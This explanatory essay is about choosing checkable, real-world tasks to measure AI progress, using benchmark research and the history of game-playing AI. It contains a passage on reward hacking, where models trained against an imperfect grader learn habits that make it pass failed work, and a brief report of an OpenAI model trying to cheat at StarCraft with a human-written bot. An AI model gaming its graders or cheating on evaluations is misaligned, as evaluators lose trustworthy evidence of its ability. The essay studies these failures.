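# Choosing checkable, real-world tasks to measure AI progress

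## What makes a task a good measure of AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems, even ones tested years apart. Stanford HAI's policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) adds to this definition that a community of researchers has adopted the tasks and the metric as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". Benchmarks cover many subjects, including school arithmetic, medical licensing questions and software faults. Buyers and regulators read the scores, so their impression of how fast AI is progressing depends partly on which tasks somebody chose to test.

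Each of these tasks is a proxy task, an easily scored task that stands in for the one people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key. Nobody needs the word problems solved, since the answers already exist. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Even a test made of real jobs is a proxy, because it uses a sample of past jobs to stand for future ones.

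Some proxies are much better than others, and three criteria help to tell them apart.

Verifiability is how reliably, quickly and cheaply someone can check a proposed result. Filling in a hard Sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. The grader is whatever determines whether a result is successful. It may be a program, the rules of a game, a human judge, another AI model or a later event, such as tomorrow's weather for a forecast made today.

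Connection to reality is the degree to which a task, its surroundings and its consequences are real rather than simulated. For example, when an AI system shops on a real website, the item may sell out partway through the order, the page layout may change overnight, and somebody pays for a wrong order, which would cost nothing on a mock website. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in a simulation and its performance in the physical or social world.

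Transfer means that success on a test carries over to other tasks or settings. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues note that success on those problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

These criteria often conflict. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark designers drafted in 2022, strongly favors easy checking. It recommends thousands of test items, one headline number and no human judges once the benchmark exists. It treats a need for human judges as a sign that "there is not a well-formed idea of what performance actually is". The guide recommends building a "microcosm" of the wider problem, but acknowledges that solving the benchmark does not mean solving the problem. A legal negotiation or a business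 plan is hard to shrink without losing most of what makes it difficult.

### Why checkable tasks are easy to train for

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), listed five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes seconds.
3. Many answers checked at once.
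4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded quality: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only sort them into right and wrong.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one, has all five. A new diet is at the other extreme, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a population. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of automated tests does the same for code. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, uses such tests.

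Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader rewards the good ones, so a fast, accurate grader provides many useful corrections per day. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check, and expects a "jagged edge" of ability, with AI much stronger on checkable tasks than on others.

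Wei points out as evidence that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. The argument from training does not depend on this record, but it also implies that whatever makes a test convenient to score makes it, or a close copy of it, convenient as training material. So a fast rise on a checkable benchmark may show how quickly AI improves at checkable tasks and little about its progress elsewhere.

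### When the grader is wrong

Graders make mistakes by accepting bad results (false passes) or rejecting good ones (false fails).

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common programs that mark mathematics answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers, typically because the form differed, such as "180 minutes" where the key had "3 hours". They wrongly rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so a benchmark that uses such a program would tend to understate the newest systems' ability. AI graders accepted many of the correct answers that the programs had rejected, but some also accepted empty characters and garbled text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found the same broad pattern, in which answer-matching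 rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. There were exceptions in both directions, depending on what the grader checks and who built it.

The effect on a score follows from a short formula, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives for AI judges and which holds for any grader with a yes-or-no verdict:

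score = (share truly solved × share of correct answers accepted) + (share not solved × false-pass rate)

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones. The grader then passes 12 of the 60 wrong answers, so the model scores 52%.

Suppose the developer trains the model further against this grader, and the model learns habits that lead the grader to pass failed work. The false-pass rate rises to 40%, but the model's skill does not change. Of the same 60 failures, 24 now pass, so the score rises 12 points to 64%. Correcting for the old false-pass rate of 20% gives (0.64 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 55%, which is still 15 points too high. A model that had really improved from 40% to 55%, with the false-pass rate still at 20%, would also score 64%.

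Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader marking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weaker grader, which agreed with a reference panel of stronger graders 76–82% of the time, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. A better grader, with 92% agreement, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the grader's initial error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but a mistake that the model can trigger at will may stall or reverse real progress, sometimes even if it is rare at first.

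Imperfect graders distort comparisons even when nobody trains models against them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Such a grader overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that. At those error rates, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 12. Researchers can estimate the error rates from a hand-labeled sample of answers and correct for them, but Fiedler shows that this is risky when they measure the rates on one model and apply them to another. On a set of biology questions, the AI judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and the shared correction put the worse model ahead with high apparent confidence.

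Such faults are common in tests of agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports an audit of ten of these tests. Seven had flaws in how they set up tasks, and seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome.

### From the test to the real task

Even with a perfect grader, a test may measure the wrong thing. "Transfer" here covers two separate questions. One is whether success on a test carries over to the real task it represents. The other is whether improving one skill also improves a different one.

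Psychologists have long studied the link between tests and real tasks as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues applied the idea to benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

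| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores by exact match with a key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses artificially constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
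| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Benchmark designers have evidently put easy checking well ahead of connection to reality. The most telling figure for transfer is the 31.2% that made a comparison with a more realistic setting, because that comparison directly tests whether a score means anything outside the test. Definitions were less solid than the 78.2% figure suggests, since almost half of them concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". In choosing tasks, 12.3% of designers relied only on readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part.

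The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024, before most of the current tests of agents came out. One reviewer read most of the papers alone. Two people read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including a precise definition, a representative sample of tasks, an analysis of errors and a precaution against contamination. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers, so that its score may reflect memorization rather than ability. GSM8K appears to be contaminated, since scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote a new set of similar problems. The remedy is to keep some tasks unpublished.

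### From one skill to another

Most of the evidence on transfer between skills comes from comparing scores across many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines such scores into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of AI models that took several benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. On this scale, Epoch AI found that the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

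A single number can summarise many benchmarks only because AI models that do well on one tend to do well on others. For pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common, Epoch AI calculated a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 across categories. Some of this correlation is due to release dates. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to produce similar rankings.

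Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two rival explanations for the rest of the correlation between benchmark scores. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets improvement everywhere. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers, whose customers want everything, pay for work on each one. Both would produce much the same correlations, but Epoch AI found one hint in favour of the contingent explanation. After the general dimension, which accounted for about half of the variation, the data contained a weak second dimension that separated out models that did well on agent tasks and comparatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. Nearly all of these models were versions of Claude, whose developer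 had concentrated on coding agents. If one ability drove everything, that effort should have improved mathematics too. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still leaves the question open, but it reports a contrary finding. AI systems have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, even though developers probably did not train them on it. It is unclear how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to check.

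*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of one leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 and a single factor dominated, but release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. (On an older leaderboard, Kearns found that the dominant factor mostly stood in for model size.) Zhu then held back each of the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed under a different family of statistical methods. These studies establish that newer and larger models are better at most things that people test, but not that training a model on one skill improves another, which would take an experiment to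 show.

### What experts add

A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. An expert baseline gives readers a comparison by showing how well skilled people do on the same task under stated conditions. For example, most people who could not follow a chess game between masters still understood what it meant for a computer to beat the world champion.

A comparison between AI and human experts depends heavily on the conditions the experts worked under. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems being tested, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt became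 the baseline, which is therefore higher than a typical expert would set. The limit on AI help makes the comparison cleaner but somewhat less representative of how researchers now work.

Few benchmarks come with this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Forty-nine of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

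Even a careful human baseline doesn't show whether a task matters, or whether an AI model that does well on it will do well on other tasks. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has usually also spent years with patients, and so has many abilities that the exam didn't test. An AI model with the same score may lack those abilities.

### The old recipe and its replacements

For several years, designers of reasoning benchmarks chose similar kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) lists four common features: the tasks were text-only, short (several hours at most for a human expert), and easy to grade, and experts did them better than AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a good example. Such tests were cheap to run and left room for AI to improve.

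The recipe stopped working because AI caught up. GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks but is now saturated, meaning that leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 text benchmarks for saturation by checking whether the gap between the top five models was larger than statistical noise. Nearly half were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level, since their scores may still differ above it.

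Epoch AI proposes dropping at least one of the four parts and accepting that the resulting tests take more time and money. Tests that drop "text only" can still be easy to grade. In one trial, its staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA flat-pack, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each piece first appeared. The top models scored around 40%. Dropping "short" allows long software projects, or a series of many card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next.

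If tasks don't have to be easy to grade, they can include work that people have to judge. Epoch AI suggests using a profession's existing judges, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official markers graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. An open-world evaluation goes further. It is a long trial in a real setting, run once or a few times and judged by people who study what the agent did.

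The last option is to set tasks that go beyond what experts have achieved. For some unsolved mathematical problems, a program could check a proposed solution. Optimisation problems, such as making numerical software run faster, have a human result to compare with, but scores can keep rising after AI has passed it.

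## Chess and Go: matches against champions

For half a century, chess was the best-known measure of progress in AI. After 1997, attention moved to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

Chess and Go are about as easy to check as a task can be. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so false passes and false fails are rare. There is also no gap between simulation and reality, because a simulated board follows the same rules as a physical one. But few tasks outside games are like this, so how much a win tells us about AI progress depends mostly on transfer to other tasks.

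### Why researchers chose chess

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, acknowledged that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for more significant problems, such as translating languages, designing circuits and routing telephone calls. The paper gives four reasons to start with chess:

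1. The rules define the allowed moves and the goal, checkmate, exactly.
2. The game is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution.
3. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to accept mechanised thinking or to narrow their idea of what thinking is.
4. Chess proceeds in separate steps, which suits a digital computer.

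Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, gave more weight to the third reason in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their view depended on chess having construct validity as a test of intelligence. People need broad intellectual abilities to play chess well, so it seemed that a machine would too.

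In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) listed as the first advantage of chess that researchers could compare a program with people at every level of ability. A program that had no chance against the world champion could still show progress by beating club players one year and masters a few years later.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, popularised a comparison between chess and *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it in the 1960s to defend computer chess against physicists who wanted the computer time. Fruit flies are less useful than elephants, but they are easier to experiment on because a generation takes two weeks to breed and thousands fit in a bottle. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the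 drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, similarly explains that researchers saw chess as a simple, familiar system that could teach them about more complex ones.

### How ratings measure skill

Chess players' positions on the ladder are known as Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how many points each will score when a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses a table for the conversion, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely matches it:

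expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If a player rated 2800 meets one rated 2600, D is 200 and the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76 points per game. Over 100 games that is 76 points, which could come from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE's regulations (2023) set K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. The stronger player in the example would therefore gain 2.4 points for a win and lose 7.6 for a defeat.

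A match score can also be converted into an estimated rating difference, which helps show how much a champion's defeat proves. However, the ratings are only relative to a pool of players who have met each other or shared opponents, and the system assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. They played a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997, at standard tournament time controls. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

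Deep Blue's method of choosing moves goes back to Shannon's paper. Shannon had estimated that a typical game of 40 moves by each side allows about 10^120 variations, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop its search early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested an evaluation function, a formula that adds up material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and adjusts for features such as weak pawns and freedom of movement.

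The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves. After Black's best reply, they lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. This procedure is called minimax.

Deep Blue applied the same principle with special hardware. According to its designers' slides from the Hot Chips engineering conference, it linked 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, which together examined about 200 million positions per second. The designers aimed to build every evaluation term found in chess books into the chip, and they added others to address known weaknesses of computer players. Grandmasters advised the team, and Deep Blue had databases of openings and endgames.

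Deep Blue's victory in 1997 surprised many computer scientists. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. McCarthy's prediction in 1989 was more accurate. Based on known techniques and expected hardware, he said a program could beat the champion within ten years.

Kasparov was the strongest expert baseline available, but the conditions were not equal. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between humans and game-playing AI, reports Kasparov's complaints that a human needs rest and that IBM should have released Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. The Deep Blue team had prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, but none of them came up in the games.

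Six games are also a small sample. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of six points, or 58%, which in FIDE's table corresponds to a lead of 57 rating points. But if two equally strong players draw half of their games, as happened in this match, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of six. The match therefore showed that a computer could compete with the world champion, but it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

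### Very fast fruit flies

A month after the match, McCarthy complained in *AI as Sport* (1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. In that case, he wrote, "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

The complaint was that tournaments reward winning by any method. Early chess programs discarded unpromising moves and examined only the rest, as people do. Around 1969, programmers found that their programs won more often if they examined every move, because the early programs sometimes discarded good ones. Programmers also dropped a Soviet technique that identified a move as bad if a similar one had failed in a similar position. McCarthy thought AI would need both methods for harder problems.

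One chess position shows how a program can pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. In a 1974 thesis, Hans Berliner used the position to argue that programs needed a global strategy. White wins by walking the king a long way around a wall of pawns, a plan that a program looking only five half-moves ahead would miss. In 1989 McCarthy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship to try it on their programs. All of them solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute-force search, with the help of a memory of positions already examined. A person solves it by noticing that Black's king has to keep guarding one pawn, so its exact moves hardly matter.

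McCarthy proposed keeping the game but changing the scoring. He suggested a tournament with one second per move on identical personal computers. He also suggested setting difficult positions and rewarding the program that found the answer after examining the fewest possibilities. Either would have kept the clear result but made raw computing power less useful.

IBM credits Deep Blue's technology with advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug research. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and its history gives no measurements to support it. IBM mainly describes applying its experience with large parallel computers to these other fields. Deep Blue's evaluation function was full of chess knowledge and had no obvious use in drug research, or even in another board game.

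### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Deep Blue's approach did not carry over directly to Go. A chess position typically has 30 or 40 legal moves, but a Go position can have up to 361. It is also hard to write a formula for who is winning in Go, because all the stones have the same value. In 1989, McCarthy estimated that the best Go program was twenty levels below the world champion, compared with three levels for chess, and argued that progress would take a totally different kind of research.

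In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of the era. Each player had two hours of thinking time per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. This match was also a small sample, since AlphaGo would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time against an equally strong player. Later versions soon proved stronger than the best human players.

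AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, a type of program that learns patterns from examples. A policy network suggested moves worth considering. It first learned to predict moves from tens of thousands of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position.

AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly followed a line of play, favouring moves that the policy network rated highly, that had turned out well so far, or that had been explored little. It evaluated the position at the end of each line with the value network and a quick simulated game, then updated its estimates for every move along the way. After many thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo played the move that the search had visited most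 often.

The policy network brought back the selective search that chess programmers had dropped. McCarthy had been right that Go programs would need it. He had also expected that they would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each separately, but AlphaGo won without an explicit procedure for that.

### From one game to several

AlphaGo's successors relied much less on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing itself. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner. After each game, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves its search had selected and the side that had won. The improved network made later searches stronger, which produced better training examples. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. No rating gap can be calculated from that score, because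 the rating formula never gives an expected score of exactly 100%.

AlphaZero, also from 2017, applied almost the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat leading programs in all three. The team's 2018 paper in *Science* reports a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a top conventional program, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. McCarthy had predicted in 1989 that search could become thousands of times more efficient, and by this count it had. The count somewhat overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, because its network does far more calculation per position.

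The learning method carried over between games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and a network that had mastered Go had no skill at chess. Canaan and colleagues also report the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, since its designers had supplied the rules and the tree search, and that it could not handle variations of a game without further training.

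### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

By the early 2020s, the best Go programs were far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether an opponent that did not play Go well could beat these programs. They targeted KataGo, a leading open-source program trained with methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's.

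Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. In normal self-play, a program instead plays opponents about as good as itself. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned the weaknesses of that specific opponent.

The researchers' first attack on KataGo exploited the scoring rules. It led KataGo to end the game early, while some of the attacker's hopeless stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but they count under the rules used for computer Go, so KataGo lost. An ordinary amateur could easily beat this attacker. Some Go players dismissed the result as a technicality, and it does reflect the scoring rules more than KataGo's play.

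The second attack is harder to dismiss. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole ring. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman strength setting, and it won some games against other leading Go programs that it had not trained against.

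People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team who ranks one level below the top amateur rank, studied it and then played KataGo without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games. A moderately experienced human player would probably see the danger to the ring.

No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because they form a circle. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the first attacker, yet that attacker beats KataGo. A high rating shows that a program beats the opponents in its pool, who all try to play well, but it is weak evidence of how the program will do against opponents who play in strange ways.

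Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each one, they trained a new attacker or adapted an old one:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the ring attack | 91% |
| The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence training | 81% |
| The researchers trained a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

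The defences gave some protection against attacks the programs had already faced, but none reliably stopped new ones. The third result suggests that the weakness is not limited to one type of network. It may come from self-play, which rarely produces the odd positions that an attacker looks for.

KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and finding the ring attack took a long automated search, so the attack does not prove that KataGo fails to understand Go. A human champion might also have weaknesses that someone could discover by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of that champion. But a person who lost once to the ring attack would learn to watch for it, while KataGo does not learn between games unless somebody retrains it.

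### What games can show about other tasks

Supporters of using games in AI research see them as a controlled setting for developing general methods, and the history of self-play is good evidence for this. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used self-play for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. AlphaZero combined self-play with deep neural networks and far more computing power. At each step, researchers could tell easily and without argument whether the new method was better.

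Critics see games as closed worlds. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the roboticist Chelsea Finn, who pointed out that AI's successes in games all came in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot cannot learn to screw on a bottle cap by practising millions of times in a simulation that gets the friction wrong. Players in chess and Go can also see the whole board, whereas a doctor or a negotiator has to act on partial information. The goal of each game is obvious, while a self-driving car has to weigh speed against law and safety.

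Canaan and colleagues argue that no game can fairly test whether an AI has human-level intelligence, because humans and machines differ too much in their bodies, speed and experience.

Later results support the supporters' claim that methods developed for games can be useful elsewhere, but also the critics' doubts about treating game scores as a measure of wider progress. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, which treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and found some that improved on the best known. Matrix multiplication is useful far outside games, but it shares the property that Finn described, since a computer can check every step exactly. Translation, which Shannon hoped chess would help to solve, instead advanced through networks trained on large amounts of human text. DeepMind also suggested that its game-playing techniques might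 help with protein folding, but AlphaFold, its successful program for that problem, learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined.

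## StarCraft II and Dota 2: video games against professional players

After AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind and another AI company, OpenAI, turned to video games with professional leagues. StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who each gather resources, build bases and direct an army. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

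### Why laboratories chose these games

OpenAI (2018) wrote that games like StarCraft II and Dota 2 begin to reflect the "messiness and continuous nature of the real world", and hoped that systems that mastered them would have uses outside games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the company's StarCraft program, described a search for games that "capture different elements of intelligence required to solve scientific and real-world problems".

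Unlike chess players, StarCraft II and Dota 2 players see only the area around their own units, so they have to scout or guess what the opponent is doing. They also act at the same time instead of taking turns. A Dota match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system chose about 20,000 actions in that time, while a chess game has about 80 moves. A StarCraft player has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and an early decision about the economy may not bring a benefit until much later. Dota also requires teamwork.

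Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that because StarCraft was popular, there were extremely skilled opponents to play against and a public that understood how hard the game was. An AI's skill could also be compared with existing player ratings, which covered about 90,000 active players on the European server alone.

Results were still easy to check because the game software identifies the winner, but it does not check how a player won. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. A win with that bot would have measured its author's skill.

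### AlphaStar

AlphaStar first learned by imitation. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the final version learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. This training alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

It then improved by playing, but ordinary self-play was not enough. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as the Go players and programs did, so a program that only learns to beat its latest self may cycle through strategies without getting stronger. DeepMind therefore set up a league of main agents, trained to beat all the others, and "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the others.

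The main agents spent much of their time playing the opponents they were least likely to beat. In these games, the chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's probability of winning and p is a constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent would play the first opponent 25 times as often as the second.

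In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. All ten games took place on one map, and both players in each game used the same race (one of three factions with different units). Komincz was one of the world's strongest players and specialized in that race, but Wünsch played a different one professionally.

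The final version trained for 44 days and could play all three races. In 2019 it played 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts, against people on the official server. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which put it above 99.8% of ranked European players.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned without any human games. It played 80% of its training games against the current version of itself and the rest against older versions. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play in ten months.

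A win or loss after 45 minutes is reliable but infrequent feedback, so OpenAI also rewarded the system for signs of progress, such as killing opponents and collecting gold. A one-against-one version trained on wins and losses alone learned about ten times more slowly. To encourage teamwork, OpenAI gradually shifted each hero's reward from its own results to the team's average.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the remaining restrictions. The final system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the neural network, decided the order in which heroes bought items.

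The small pool of heroes made choosing a team easier, as well as the fighting. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a match, and an earlier version of OpenAI Five chose by estimating its chance of winning with every possible pair of line-ups. Irpan (2019) calculated that 17 heroes allow 9,801,792 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. With 117 heroes, the same formula gives about 45 quadrillion. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25, but after several weeks of training, the system's play with the new heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of players, too weak for professional opponents.

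In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost a game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost two games to top players at The International, Dota's main championship. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A team only as strong as OG would win both games a quarter of the time, so this match, like Deep Blue's, was weak evidence that the winner was better.

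### How players found weaknesses

A few days later, OpenAI opened the system to the public to find out whether people could reliably beat it. Over four days, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Excluding all the abandoned games lowers the win rate only to 99.0%.

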